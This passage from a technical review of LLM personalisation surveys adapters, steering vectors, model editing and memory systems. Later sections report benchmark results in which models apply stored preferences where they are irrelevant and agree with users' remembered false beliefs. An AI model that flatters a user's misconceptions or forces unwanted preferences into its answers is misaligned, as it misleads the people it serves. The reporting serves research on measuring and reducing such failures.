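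The gain in ROUGE came at least partly from using the right user's texts. When the researchers gave the hypernetwork another user's texts, its score on reviews fell from 34.79 to 33.10, below the adapter with no user data. The training method also explains part of the conflict between the ROUGE and cross-entropy results. The main version learned to imitate the predictions of the model that reads texts in the prompt. A version trained without this imitation had a lower cross-entropy than the adapter with no user data and still a higher ROUGE-1 score than the other methods.

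Which method does better therefore depends on the measure, and neither one measures the user's satisfaction. Augenstein and colleagues didn't have people or a model judge compare the texts. They also gave each adapter only eight examples and two training steps, so their test is weak evidence of how well per-user training can work.

### Steering a frozen model

A system can also personalise a model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, without changing any weights. UPSHIFT, by Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), uses the user's feedback on earlier answers to learn how to change the activations.

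Suppose the assistant writes a long travel plan, the user says "make it shorter" and "don't use a table", and the assistant revises it. UPSHIFT records the model's average activations at one layer for the first answer, h₀, and for the final one, h₁. It averages the difference over the user's S past conversations and adds the result, multiplied by a strength α, when the model answers a new question:

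v = (1/S) Σ (h₁ − h₀), then h ← h + αv

Changes specific to one conversation, such as a corrected date, should mostly cancel out, leaving those the user asks for repeatedly. For a layer with 4,096 activations, v takes about 8 KB.

The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users based on LinkedIn profiles, each of whom had 60 conversations with the assistant. On new topics, a model judge that could see the profile preferred the steered answers. Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, a score also used to rank chess players, rose from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80 per cent of comparisons.

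Much of this improvement may not be personal. For five of the users, the researchers also tested other people's vectors. On Qwen3-8B, the user's own vector scored only 32 to 72 points higher, which corresponds to winning 55 to 60 per cent of comparisons. Many people ask for similar revisions, so anyone's vector may change answers in ways that many people like. The LinkedIn profiles also contain no preferences about answers, so the judge had to guess what each person would like.

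A single steering vector can't easily represent several preferences or apply them only in some situations. For example, a user might want short travel plans but detailed explanations of tax forms. Wang and colleagues also note that steering requires access to the model's activations, which companies that offer only the model's text output don't provide.

Learned habits can also conflict with what the user wants at the moment. Someone who usually writes tersely may ask for a warm thank-you card. Song and colleagues found that instructions like this can override a learned style, and built a plug-in, PsPLUG, whose strength a developer can adjust. When they asked for titles in a warm, humorous style, retrieval's ROUGE-1 score fell from 45.9 to 25.9, while PsPLUG's rose from 46.3 to 47.6. But the reference titles were the users' own, which they hadn't been asked to make warm or funny, so a method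 could lose points for following the instruction. In a separate test on tweets, PsPLUG got the highest scores for following the requested style, so it didn't ignore the instruction there.

### Habits and single facts

Most of these tests measure how well a model imitates a person's habits. Adapters suit this task because hundreds of records can all reinforce the same habit. A preference such as "I don't like jazz" may appear only once, and one training example among hundreds may have little effect on an adapter. A note or a successful search can instead put that preference in the prompt. Augenstein and colleagues recommend a similar division, with adapters for long-term traits such as tone and the prompt for information that a particular request needs.

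Model editing is meant to write single facts into the weights. In *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained small changes that link a subject to a target, such as "food preference" to "ice cream". One method, ROME, worked when the question named the subject directly but failed on rephrased questions, indirect questions (such as what to have for dessert) and requests for recommendations. Training each edit on several synonyms for the subject and target made other editing methods work better on rephrased and indirect questions.

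On questions from PrefEval, edited models continued to acknowledge the user's preference through ten turns of unrelated conversation. By the eighth turn, models that had the preference only in their context acknowledged it in less than 20 per cent of answers. The comparison is weak because these models got no reminder and the test didn't include retrieval. An answer could also pass by acknowledging the preference without following it.

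The edits may also have benefited from using words in the user's question. In the paper's example, a user with a peanut allergy asks about restaurants in Thailand, and the edit links "restaurants" to "peanut-free". The user didn't mention restaurants when describing the allergy, so an assistant that edits its weights before the question arrives would have no basis for making that link.

An edit took between a fraction of a second and 14 seconds, depending on the method, and had little effect on the model's general knowledge or reasoning. But *PersonaEdit* (2026) warns that writing all of a real user's many preferences into the weights takes a lot of computation and may worsen catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old abilities. It therefore adds only a representative selection, which could leave out an unusual preference.

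### Changing or deleting a preference

If the user starts to like jazz, correcting a written note is enough, but retraining an adapter may not work because the user's records still contain years of complaints about jazz. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that OPPU trains on the whole history and has no way to handle interests that change or conflict.

Keeping separate weights for each user makes it easier to delete everything about a person. In *Separable Expert Architecture*, Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026) store all of one person's weights and vectors in a folder of 2 to 5 MB and never train the shared weights on users' data, so deleting the folder removes that person's influence on the model. To test this, they compared answers written without the folder with answers from the model before personalisation. They report that between 82 and 89 per cent of the checks passed, and attribute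 the failures to random variation in the answers.

Separate weights matter because a person's data is very hard to remove from shared ones. OPPU's first stage and hypernetwork training both use many people's records. If one of those people later deletes their adapter, the effect of their records on the shared weights remains.

Removing one preference from an adapter is harder than deleting the whole adapter. The exact method is to retrain on everything except the unwanted records, but *U-CAN* (2026) describes doing this for every request as often impractical. A hypernetwork avoids retraining because it can generate a new adapter from the corrected history in one pass. Both methods need the user's history as text, so the system must still store and protect the original conversations after moving preferences into weights.

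Adapters and steering vectors also work only with the model they were made for. When a developer replaces that model, every user needs new ones, but the new model can immediately use a written preference such as "dislikes jazz".

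## How well each strategy carries over to new cases

After a developer chooses a strategy, users' histories grow, users ask about subjects they have never discussed, new people sign up, and the developer may switch to a new base model. A strategy may work well after some of these changes and fail after others.

### Longer histories

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B on conversations with at most ten unrelated turns between the preference and the question. When tested with 70 such turns, the version trained with ten followed far more preferences than those trained with fewer. Training on short gaps therefore carried over to longer ones, at least up to 70 turns.

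*PersonaMem-v2* trained and tested its models on histories of up to 32,000 tokens, so it's unclear how well they would work on longer ones. The version that writes notes could read 128,000 tokens by making about four times as many updates. But its notes can't exceed 2,048 tokens, so they would have to leave out more of the history.

A longer history may also contain more evidence against the user's real preference. Yoon and colleagues measure this with an interference score for their tool-calling requests. If R past choices support the preference, C conflict with it and U have nothing to do with it, the score is

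I = (4C + 0.25U) / (R + 4C + 0.25U)

Suppose a user who likes cheap options has made three cheap choices and 12 unrelated ones. The score is 3/6 = 0.5. One stay in a luxury hotel would raise it to 7/10 = 0.7, as would 16 more unrelated choices. The researchers chose these weights themselves, but the weights roughly match how models did with the full history. Models scored about 23 points lower when the share of conflicting choices was ten percentage points higher, but only 1.4 points lower when the share of unrelated choices was ten percentage points higher.

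Every method did worse on the 20% of requests with the most interference than on the 20% with the least. The hardest requests combined conflicting evidence with a value the user had never chosen. On these, PREFINE's checked description scored 17.4, compared with 12.3 for the full history and 8.6 for A-MEM's linked notes.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite effect on PrefEval. When they added a contradictory preference earlier in a 100-turn conversation, the model followed the later preference more often than when the user had stated only one. The results probably differ because the user in PrefEval states both preferences outright and the later one counts, whereas the model has to infer unstated preferences from the tool-calling histories by judging which kind of choice is more common.

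### New subjects

RealPref's inferred preferences test whether a model can apply what it knows about a user to another subject. For example, someone who cooks at home, hikes instead of going to the gym and buys only cruelty-free cosmetics would probably like natural cleaning products. Guo and colleagues asked about inferred preferences after 37,000 tokens of history, in which the user had revealed only the preferences they were inferred from.

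A reminder improved the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and the two Qwen3 models scored higher on inferred preferences with a reminder than on the original preferences without one. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still scored lower.

The weaker models seldom used even the original preferences without a reminder, so their unaided scores were easy to beat. Beating those scores doesn't mean that these models generalise better. The GPT-5 models already used many preferences unprompted, and their remaining gap is more likely to reflect the difficulty of the inference. A fairer comparison would include a reminder with both kinds of question.

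Some of the inferences are also debatable. One user in the benchmark likes street food, quirky guesthouses and theatrical make-up, which is supposed to imply that she dislikes formulaic blockbusters. The researchers checked by hand that such conclusions were reasonable, but a real person with those tastes could easily love blockbusters.

Yoon and colleagues' benchmark has a more objective answer key. For most requests, the missing value depends on one of a few simple preferences, such as low cost, and a fixed table lists the choices that express each one. It divides requests into three types. In recall, the user has chosen the missing value several times, such as economy class on earlier flights. In induction, they have chosen it once, and choices elsewhere support it. In transfer, they have never chosen it, so the model has to work it out from things like cheap restaurants and compact cars.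 These are the averages over five models for bare requests:

| What the model received | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| Retrieved messages | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 |
| Mem0 | 40.8 | 37.3 | 15.7 |
| LangMem | 44.6 | 43.0 | 16.5 |
| A-MEM | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| PREFINE | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

A-MEM scored almost 15 points higher on recall than giving the model the full history, but 4 points lower on transfer. Its notes keep the content of each exchange, which helps when the user wants the same thing again but provides little useful information when the user first asks for a flight. PREFINE was the only method to beat the full history on transfer, and it still scored less than half as high there as on recall.

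PREFINE's lead was much smaller in a second test, in which the researchers added seven new functions after the systems had written their notes. On bare requests, PREFINE scored 43.7 with Qwen3-8B and 66.7 with GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 41.0 and 66.0 for LangMem's structured profile. All the memory systems and plain retrieval scored higher here than the full history.

Fine-tuned models have been given an easier test. Zhao and colleagues' model did well on topics that were not in its training data, but each test question still came with a preference about the same topic. A model trained on travel might see "I don't eat meat" and then a question about dinner, so it didn't have to infer the user's taste in food from their taste in hotels.

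The evidence for per-user adapters is even narrower. Tan and colleagues trained and tested each adapter on a single task, so their results don't show whether an adapter trained on someone's film tags would help a model choose a restaurant for that person.

### New question formats

A model can learn to use preferences in one format and do worse in another, as Qwen3-4B did after training on only one kind of *PersonaMem-v2* question.

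The paper doesn't make clear whether the losses, 13.1 per cent on free answers and 18.2 per cent on multiple choice, are percentage points or percentages of the original score. On multiple choice, the model would fall behind GPT-5-Chat either way, dropping from 53.8 per cent to 35.6 or 44.0, compared with GPT-5-Chat's 45.6. On free answers, it would drop from 56.0 per cent to 42.9 or 48.7, compared with GPT-5-Chat's 46.2, so it would keep its lead only if the losses are percentages of the original score. The small trained model's advantage therefore depended partly on having practised the test's format.

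The test format can also change which prompt or workflow scores best. In free answers after ten turns, a reminder beat retrieval by about seven points for both Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. On multiple-choice questions after ten turns, retrieval was ahead for both, by one point for one model and five for the other. Multiple-choice questions already include an instruction to pick the option that fits the user's preference, so a reminder adds less. A developer who uses multiple-choice scores to choose a strategy for a chat assistant could therefore pick the wrong one.

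### New users

A reminder or a shared fine-tuned model needs no stored record of a new user. If the user's first message is "I don't like jazz", the model can use that preference when it answers the second. An adapter trained separately for each user has no data to train on at that point.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, studied how well one model can adapt to different users from a very short record of each user's choices. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the choices of many synthetic users. For each new question, the model sees a few of the user's earlier choices between two answers and writes an answer to suit that user. The length of the record limits how finely the model can distinguish users, because N choices between two options can separate at most 2ᴺ kinds of user. Four choices allow at most 16 kinds, and eight allow 256.

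On a review-writing task, the researchers compared users from the training data with "interpolated" users, whose tastes fall between those of the training users. The scores measure how often a model judge rated an answer above one from the original model, which had no information about the user.

| Method, with eight past choices | Training users | Interpolated users |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, choices in the prompt | 69.1% | 59.1% |
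| Trained model | 80.4% | 73.6% |
| Trained model that first describes the user | 92.3% | 84.6% |

The trained model did about seven points worse on the interpolated users, probably because they were harder to write for rather than because training carried over imperfectly. The original model, which had trained on neither group, also did worse on them, by ten points.

These users still resembled the ones in training. Augenstein and colleagues expect hypernetworks to work poorly for people whose traits are unlike those of anyone in the training data, because a hypernetwork generates adapters based on what suited similar users. They expect the same of a shared model that reads the user's texts in its prompt. They think only separate fine-tuning is likely to bring such people a large improvement. They haven't tested these predictions, which apply more to writing style than to stated facts. A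 model can easily follow a note such as "dislikes jazz" even if nobody in the training data disliked jazz.

They also recommend training hypernetworks on data from actual users, so that unusual people are less likely to fall outside the training distribution. This requires privacy protection, such as differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what anyone can learn about one person from the trained hypernetwork. The noise can lower the hypernetwork's quality.

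### New base models

Text is the easiest to move to another model, because notes about the user and the original conversations don't depend on the model that reads them. A search index doesn't either, unless the developer trained the search on one model's answers.

Yoon and colleagues tested how well notes carry over from one model to another. Three models wrote PREFINE's descriptions of the users, and five models then used those descriptions for bare requests. In each cell, the first number is the average for all three types of request, and the second is for transfer requests alone.

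| Model that used the notes | Notes by Qwen3-8B | Notes by Gemma 4 12B | Notes by GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 / 35.3 | 66.2 / 32.1 | 66.2 / 39.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.4 / 18.2 | 56.4 / 12.1 | 61.7 / 29.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 62.0 / 34.8 | 62.7 / 31.7 | 62.1 / 39.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5 / 15.9 | 56.3 / 11.3 | 60.6 / 27.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.3 / 18.7 | 51.4 / 11.7 | 52.1 / 24.7 |

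Models did not consistently score higher with their own notes than with another model's. Qwen3-8B scored five points higher with GPT-OSS-20B's notes than with its own, and Gemma 4 12B scored less than a point higher with its own notes than with any other model's.

GPT-5's average score barely depended on which model wrote the notes, but its recall and transfer scores moved in opposite directions. With Gemma's notes it scored 89.7 on recall and 32.1 on transfer, and with GPT-OSS-20B's notes it scored 82.3 and 39.9. The other four models showed the same pattern. Gemma's notes may stay closer to the user's actual choices, while GPT-OSS-20B's may describe those choices more generally. Replacing the model that writes the notes can therefore change which kinds of question the assistant handles well, even if its average score stays the same.

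In a smaller test on RealPref, Guo and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write Mem0's notes on a 142,000-token history and Qwen3-235B answer using them. When users had revealed their preferences through scattered feedback, awareness of those preferences averaged 4.29 out of 5 with the notes and 3.70 with retrieved conversation turns. When users had stated their preferences outright, the scores were nearly equal, at 4.48 and 4.45. The test shows that one model can use another's notes, but not whether Qwen3-235B would have done better with its own, because it didn't include that comparison.

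A prompt can also be reused with a new model, but it may not have the same effect. PrefEval's reminder helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet much less than it helped the older Claude 3 Sonnet, so developers need to retest their prompts whenever they change models.

Changes to the weights are much harder to move to a new model, because an adapter adds its correction BA to a particular matrix W. If the new model's matrices have different dimensions, the correction can't be added. If only the values in W have changed, it can be added, but training fitted it to the old values. It might still help after a small update, but there is little reason to expect it to help after a complete retraining.

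Augenstein and colleagues' hypernetwork uses the phone's language model to process the user's texts, then generates an adapter for that same model. A new base model would therefore require a new hypernetwork, which could generate new adapters from the same texts.

A new model also needs its own round of shared fine-tuning, but it can reuse the training examples, with some care if they contain the old model's answers. Zhao and colleagues' examples are answers that Mistral 7B wrote with a reminder, and a stronger model trained on them could learn to write like Mistral 7B. It would make more sense to have the new model write its own answers.

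### Real people

Singh and colleagues trained their model only on synthetic people, then tested it on real ones. They recruited 50 participants, split evenly by gender and continent. Each participant first chose between pairs of answers, and the model used these choices as a record of their preferences. Participants then compared the model's answers to new questions with another model's, shown in random order. The study used 11 questions.

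| Compared with | Synthetic users | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.6% | 68.2% |
| Model fine-tuned to imitate varied answers | Not reported | 72.3% |

People clearly preferred the trained model's answers, but by a smaller margin than the synthetic users did. Some of this gap comes from how the researchers measured the synthetic users' preferences. A model judge decided which answers each synthetic user would prefer, both in the training data and in the test, so the model was trained to produce answers that this kind of judge prefers. The researchers also dropped comparisons in which the judge changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the answers, which would remove many near-ties.

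It's less clear how much of the 68.2 per cent comes from personalisation. In the test with synthetic users, a model with ordinary preference training, which ignores who is asking, beat the original model 72.4 per cent of the time. About two-thirds of the personalised model's advantage over an even split could therefore have come from answers that suit people in general. The human study didn't include that model or test answers based on another participant's choices, which would have shown whether using the right person's record mattered.

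Singh and colleagues credit the variety and consistency of their synthetic data for the transfer to real people. To add variety, a model listed different viewpoints on a question before writing answers, such as learning to cook from videos, from a recipe book or in a class. Consistency was a problem when user descriptions left out details. If a description doesn't mention diet, the judge might prefer a vegan cake for a user in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. The researchers had a model fill such gaps until the judge's choices were stable. This cut the average entropy of the choices, a measure of their unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13. For comparison, a judge that picks one of two answers two-thirds of the time has an entropy of about 0.64, and one that picks the same answer 97 per cent of the time has an entropy of about 0.13. But the human study used only one version of the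 data, so it can't show how much either feature helped.

The participants also gave the model unusually convenient evidence, in the form of direct choices made just before the test. A user who complains about a saxophone solo in March and asks about New Orleans in October gives the model much less evidence. Written memory has to handle such cases, and the human evidence for it is less favourable. The 87 people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* slightly preferred answers that didn't use their stored memories. Guo and colleagues suggest a long-term study of people on a real chat platform, which could test whether methods developed on synthetic histories still help when users reveal their preferences over months of ordinary use.

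## Preferences applied where they do not belong

A method can raise preference following simply by making a model use everything it knows about the user more often. This can lead to over-personalisation, which means using a known preference where it is irrelevant, unwanted or harmful to the answer. Suppose the user who dislikes jazz asks for help with a child's school project on Louis Armstrong. An unaided model that overlooks the dislike gives a normal answer. The reminder to consider the user's tastes, which improved the New Orleans plan, could make this answer worse by leading the model to apologise for the subject or suggest a different musician.

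### What goes wrong

An irrelevant preference can dominate a model's answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes challenging routes when travelling and asks for a family-friendly weekend drive with a child. GPT-4.1 suggested an unpaved gravel road, a hike on a wild stretch of the Great Wall and a trek along a stream.

A model can also apply a remembered preference from one part of a user's life to another. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had models write to banks, tax offices and other formal recipients on behalf of invented users. One user's stored preferences included a humorous tone, and a model greeted the bank's loan officer with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!"

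The third kind of failure is agreement with a false belief. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user mentions learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space with the naked eye, and later asks neutrally whether it is. A model that treats the stored remark as evidence answers yes. Putting misleading memories like this before factual questions lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1 to 40.2 per cent.

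### Why tests of following miss the problem

BenchPreS has ten invented users, each with five preferences about how the assistant should write, and 39 formal writing tasks. Three of the researchers independently judged which preferences suited each task, and they kept only the unanimous cases. Bold formatting may help in a message to a tax office, for example, but jokes don't. A model then gets two scores: A, the share of suitable preferences it applies, and M, the share of unsuitable ones it applies anyway. If w is the share of cases in which the preference belongs in the answer, then

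share of wrong decisions = w(1 − A) + (1 − w)M

When every question calls for the preference, w is 1 and M drops out. A model that applied every preference everywhere would then get a perfect score. PrefEval is close to this extreme.

Gemini 3 Pro applied 88.7 per cent of the suitable preferences and GPT-5.2 applied 87.3 per cent, so a test that measured only this would rank Gemini slightly higher. But Gemini also applied 86.5 per cent of the unsuitable preferences, compared with 41.0 per cent for GPT-5.2. All ten models in the study could list the stored preferences perfectly when asked, so poor recall did not cause the errors. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in two model families raised the rates at which they applied both suitable and unsuitable preferences.

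Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, found a similar split among 18 models. Their benchmark has 200 questions that test for leakage, 200 for undue agreement with the user's beliefs, and 100 on which the stored memories help. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2 per cent of the helpful-memory questions but leaked on 18 per cent of the leakage questions. GPT-5.2 leaked on 4 per cent but failed to make full use of helpful memories on 23 per cent. The median model leaked on 53 per cent of the leakage questions and agreed unduly on 97.8 per cent of the belief questions.

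Those medians don't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use. The researchers used a search procedure to find cases where models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers went wrong.

### When the right course is to ignore a preference

RPEval, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, pairs a stored preference with an everyday question and labels each pair by whether the model should ignore the preference, include it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. The final test set has 953 human-checked pairs. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks the label. In the written version, it answers the question, and GPT-4.1 judges whether the answer treats the preference as the label requires.

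The table gives accuracy on the pairs where ignoring the preference was correct. In both versions, the prompt included an instruction to decide whether the preference applied.

| | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 8% |

Random guessing among the three labels would get 33 per cent, so most of the models had a strong bias towards using the preference. When given three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people rejected all of them in 75 per cent of cases, while GPT-5 never rejected them all.

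Feng and colleagues offer mixed evidence for their conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Multiple-choice accuracy falls from DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst. In written answers, Qwen did best by a wide margin, while the other three were about equally bad. Qwen's lead there may be partly because it tends to miss preferences even when they are relevant. It correctly handled only 66 per cent of the preferences that should have determined the answer, compared with 98 to 100 per cent for the larger models.

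### What a memory system adds

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared six models without memory, with retrieval, and with three systems that write notes. Its 1,700 questions concern 20 people from the LoCoMo conversations. Some questions are unrelated to the person's interests, and others only seem related. Another set invites the model to accept a false fact, a false memory or a one-sided moral claim. The rest, about half, test for repetition.

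These are the scores for GPT-4o-mini, where 100 means no over-personalisation:

| Memory | Unrelated questions | Seemingly related questions | False facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 38.6 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 41.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 37.8 | 40.5 |

Adding memory lowered the overall score of all six models, by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model that knows nothing about the user can't bring the user up. The results on false facts are more informative, because a model without memory can accept those too. GPT-4o-mini accepted them far more often when it had notes or past turns to draw on.

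The repetition score is 1 minus the average similarity between answers to different questions about the same interest. It also fell with memory, but it's a crude measure, since an assistant that correctly respects a preference will give somewhat similar answers. Jiang and colleagues test something closer to what annoys people, which is whether the assistant stops steering every new answer back to a preference that several answers have already used.

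Hu and colleagues also looked for a cause and found that the memory systems returned notes even when none was relevant. The models then gave each token of those notes more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. Hu and colleagues describe this as memory hijacking the answer. Attention alone can't establish this, because a model could attend to a note and still leave it out of the answer.

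RPEval tests this more directly, though on only one example. A user who enjoys lively gatherings asked for a Valentine's Day gift for a moody cat. Including the stored preference sharply raised the probability of words such as "reunion" and "lively" appearing in the answer, from almost zero without it.

### Notes that keep the mistake and lose the correction

Models can agree with a user's false beliefs more often when given a written memory of a conversation than when given the full conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated short conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or a moral question. They then asked the model a question that the misconception would lead someone to get wrong. They mainly measured how often a model that answered correctly with no history switched to the user's wrong answer.

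On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 per cent of the time with the full conversation, 18.1 per cent with notes from a system called Zep, and 41.2 per cent with notes from Mem0. The effect on science and medicine was much smaller, and Mem0's notes raised the rate from 1.1 to 3.5 per cent.

This seems to happen because Mem0 records what the user believes and leaves out the assistant's reply. When the simulated assistant argued against the misconception instead of supporting it, later agreement on the moral questions barely changed with Mem0 (43.7 to 42.1 per cent). With Zep, whose notes keep more of what the assistant said, it fell from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent. When the user then admitted the mistake, agreement with Mem0 fell to 6.9 per cent.

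Keeping the whole conversation isn't always enough, however. In MemSyco-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3 per cent of one set of factual questions correctly with no memory and 61.7 per cent when given the full dialogue. Those dialogues mention the misleading detail in passing, so they may not contain a correction.

### Prompts that ask for restraint

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to use a preference only where it fits. Yoon and colleagues tested such an instruction on four models:

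| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied: before | After | Suitable preferences applied: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

The instruction did lower wanted personalisation, but not by much. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it reduces the total as long as

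w < (fall in M) / (fall in M + fall in A)

This is 88 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 and between 92 and 96 per cent for the other three. The instruction is therefore worth including unless nearly every stored preference belongs in nearly every answer. On a benchmark where every preference belongs in every answer, the instruction would lower every model's score, and a developer who relied on that benchmark would remove the instruction.

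Other tests showed larger losses. Xiang and colleagues found that telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory with caution helped when a memory conflicted with the evidence, but cut performance by 13 to 21 per cent on questions where the user wanted personalisation. Asking "Are you sure?" cut performance on those questions by 22 to 46 per cent. BenchPreS may understate the loss because it contains only clear-cut cases. A model can more easily tell that jokes don't belong in a loan application than decide whether a taste for fine tableware matters on a camping trip.

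How well an instruction works also depends on its wording and the model. RPEval's reminder says that some preferences may be inappropriate and that the model can ignore them. It did not help GPT-4.1 ignore preferences in its written answers, of which 2 per cent were right with the reminder and 6 per cent without it. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite the instructions after reading examples of failures. The resulting prompt sorts memories by relevance and forbids treating the user's opinions as facts. It gave a better balance than a blanket instruction to ignore memories, which also suppressed the useful ones.

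In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, telling the model to use memories more selectively removed the harm they did but produced no clear benefit. The study's 87 participants judged answers written under three instructions. When the prompt encouraged the model to use memories wherever possible, they preferred the answer with memories 34.6 per cent of the time and the one without 49.3 per cent. When it allowed only memories that would meaningfully improve the answer, the figures were 43.3 and 40.6 per cent. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory changed the answer substantially, so the results don't describe everyday questions, where the two answers may hardly differ.

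### Grouping the notes

A prompt can also change how the notes look. Assistants commonly insert them as one flat list. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, had a model sort them under headings instead:

> Music: dislikes jazz
> Health: has a pollen allergy
> Work: prefers short emails

Sorting the notes under eleven fixed headings, without changing the notes themselves, reduced leakage on PersistBench by an average of 5.7 points across seven models. Letting the sorting model add its own headings, such as "family", reduced it by 8.8 points, and every model improved. Failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, from 23.3 to 20.7 per cent. A deeper tree of headings and subheadings reduced leakage by only 4.2 points.

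Grouping hardly affected agreement with the user's beliefs, which stayed at about 95 per cent. This makes sense, because a false belief about health appears under the right heading when the user asks about health. A heading also can't help much when a memory belongs to several parts of life. The test cases had at most 16 memories, but a real user may have hundreds.

### Checking relevance before inserting a note

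A workflow can keep irrelevant notes out of the prompt by dropping those whose similarity to the question falls below a threshold, or by having a separate model choose which to keep. The table compares both methods with grouping on PersistBench. The results for the 0.6 threshold and the model's choice come from Pulipaka and colleagues, and the rest come from Hannoon and colleagues, who tested a different set of models.

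| Remedy | Change in leakage | Change in failures to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold of 0.6 | −50 points | +77 points |
| Similarity threshold of 0.5 | −32 points | +48 points |
| Separate model chooses | −19 points | +8 points |
| Grouping, fixed headings | −6 points | +1 point |
| Grouping, flexible headings | −9 points | −3 points |

The thresholds prevent leakage mostly by discarding memories, useful and useless alike. A similarity search can miss useful memories and also retrieve useless ones. For example, "I don't like jazz" closely resembles a question about a school project on jazz. Feng and colleagues used similarity to assign RPEval's three labels and got 36 per cent right, about the same as guessing.

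The RP-Reasoner workflow infers a user's intention partly from how they worded the question. For example, a user who loves fine tableware might ask for a checklist for camping with a dog. One model call ranks the possible intentions by how well the question would express each. Ignoring the preference ranks first, because someone who wanted elegant bowls would probably have mentioned them. Another call ranks the intentions by how plausible they are for a person with this taste. The workflow adds the two ranks for each intention and writes an answer to fit the one with the lowest total.

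With one preference at a time, this raised the three larger models' scores on preferences they should ignore from 2–7 per cent to 70–72 per cent. Their scores fell by at most 6 points where the preference was wanted. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 46 to 78 per cent on preferences it should ignore, but lost 16 points on preferences that should have appeared alongside general advice.

The workflow helped much less when relevant and irrelevant preferences appeared together, as they usually do in a real store of notes. In those cases, GPT-4.1 handled 59 per cent of individual preferences correctly with or without the workflow. Feng and colleagues also report that the workflow resolved about 80 per cent of the failures they collected from a commercial assistant. By their stricter count, it handled every preference correctly in 73 per cent of these failures, compared with 48 per cent for a plain prompt.

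For false beliefs, changing what goes into the notes works better than filtering them afterwards. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 and checked each against a multiple-choice version of LoCoMo:

| Version | Agreement with the user's moral misconception | Recall on LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mem0 | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that notes may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes also drawn from the assistant's messages | 20.3% | 75.2% |
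| Summaries of both sides instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Only the warning reduced recall, by a point. But LoCoMo tests memory for facts, so these figures don't show whether the assistant still follows preferences when it should. The summaries have no way to replace old information, so contradictions would build up over a long history. The version that includes the assistant's messages attributes them to the user, so it often records the misconception and its correction as one confused belief.

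### Rewards for using memory well

Training can cause over-personalisation as well as cure it. Balepur and colleagues trained a model only on relevant descriptions of users, and it then followed irrelevant ones too. As they propose, the training data should include questions whose best answer leaves the preference out, such as the one about Louis Armstrong.

A reward could then score the use of memory directly. The judge in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does this with three of its 12 features: whether the memories are relevant to the question, whether they justify what the answer assumes about the user, and whether the answer assumes more than the question warrants. If x is the list of differences between an answer with memories and one without, the judge estimates the chance that the user prefers the answer with memories as

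P = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂)

and learns b and the weights from participants' choices. Relevant memories and justified assumptions raised the estimate, while unwarranted assumptions lowered it. A reward of this kind would therefore not simply punish every use of memory. The three memory features alone predicted 62.5 per cent of clear preferences and the other nine predicted 67.0 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent for all 12 together.

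Nobody yet knows how training on this reward would affect preference following where users want it. Yoon and colleagues suggest a different source of training data, the written reasoning models produced when they succeeded in leaving out an unsuitable preference. In that reasoning, the models often listed the stored preferences, judged each one against the recipient and the task, and excluded those that clashed. This approach is also untested.

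## What each strategy costs

Getting a model to use or ignore a preference takes extra text, extra model calls or training. Some of these are needed only once, while others are needed for every question.

### Once for everyone, once per user, or on every question

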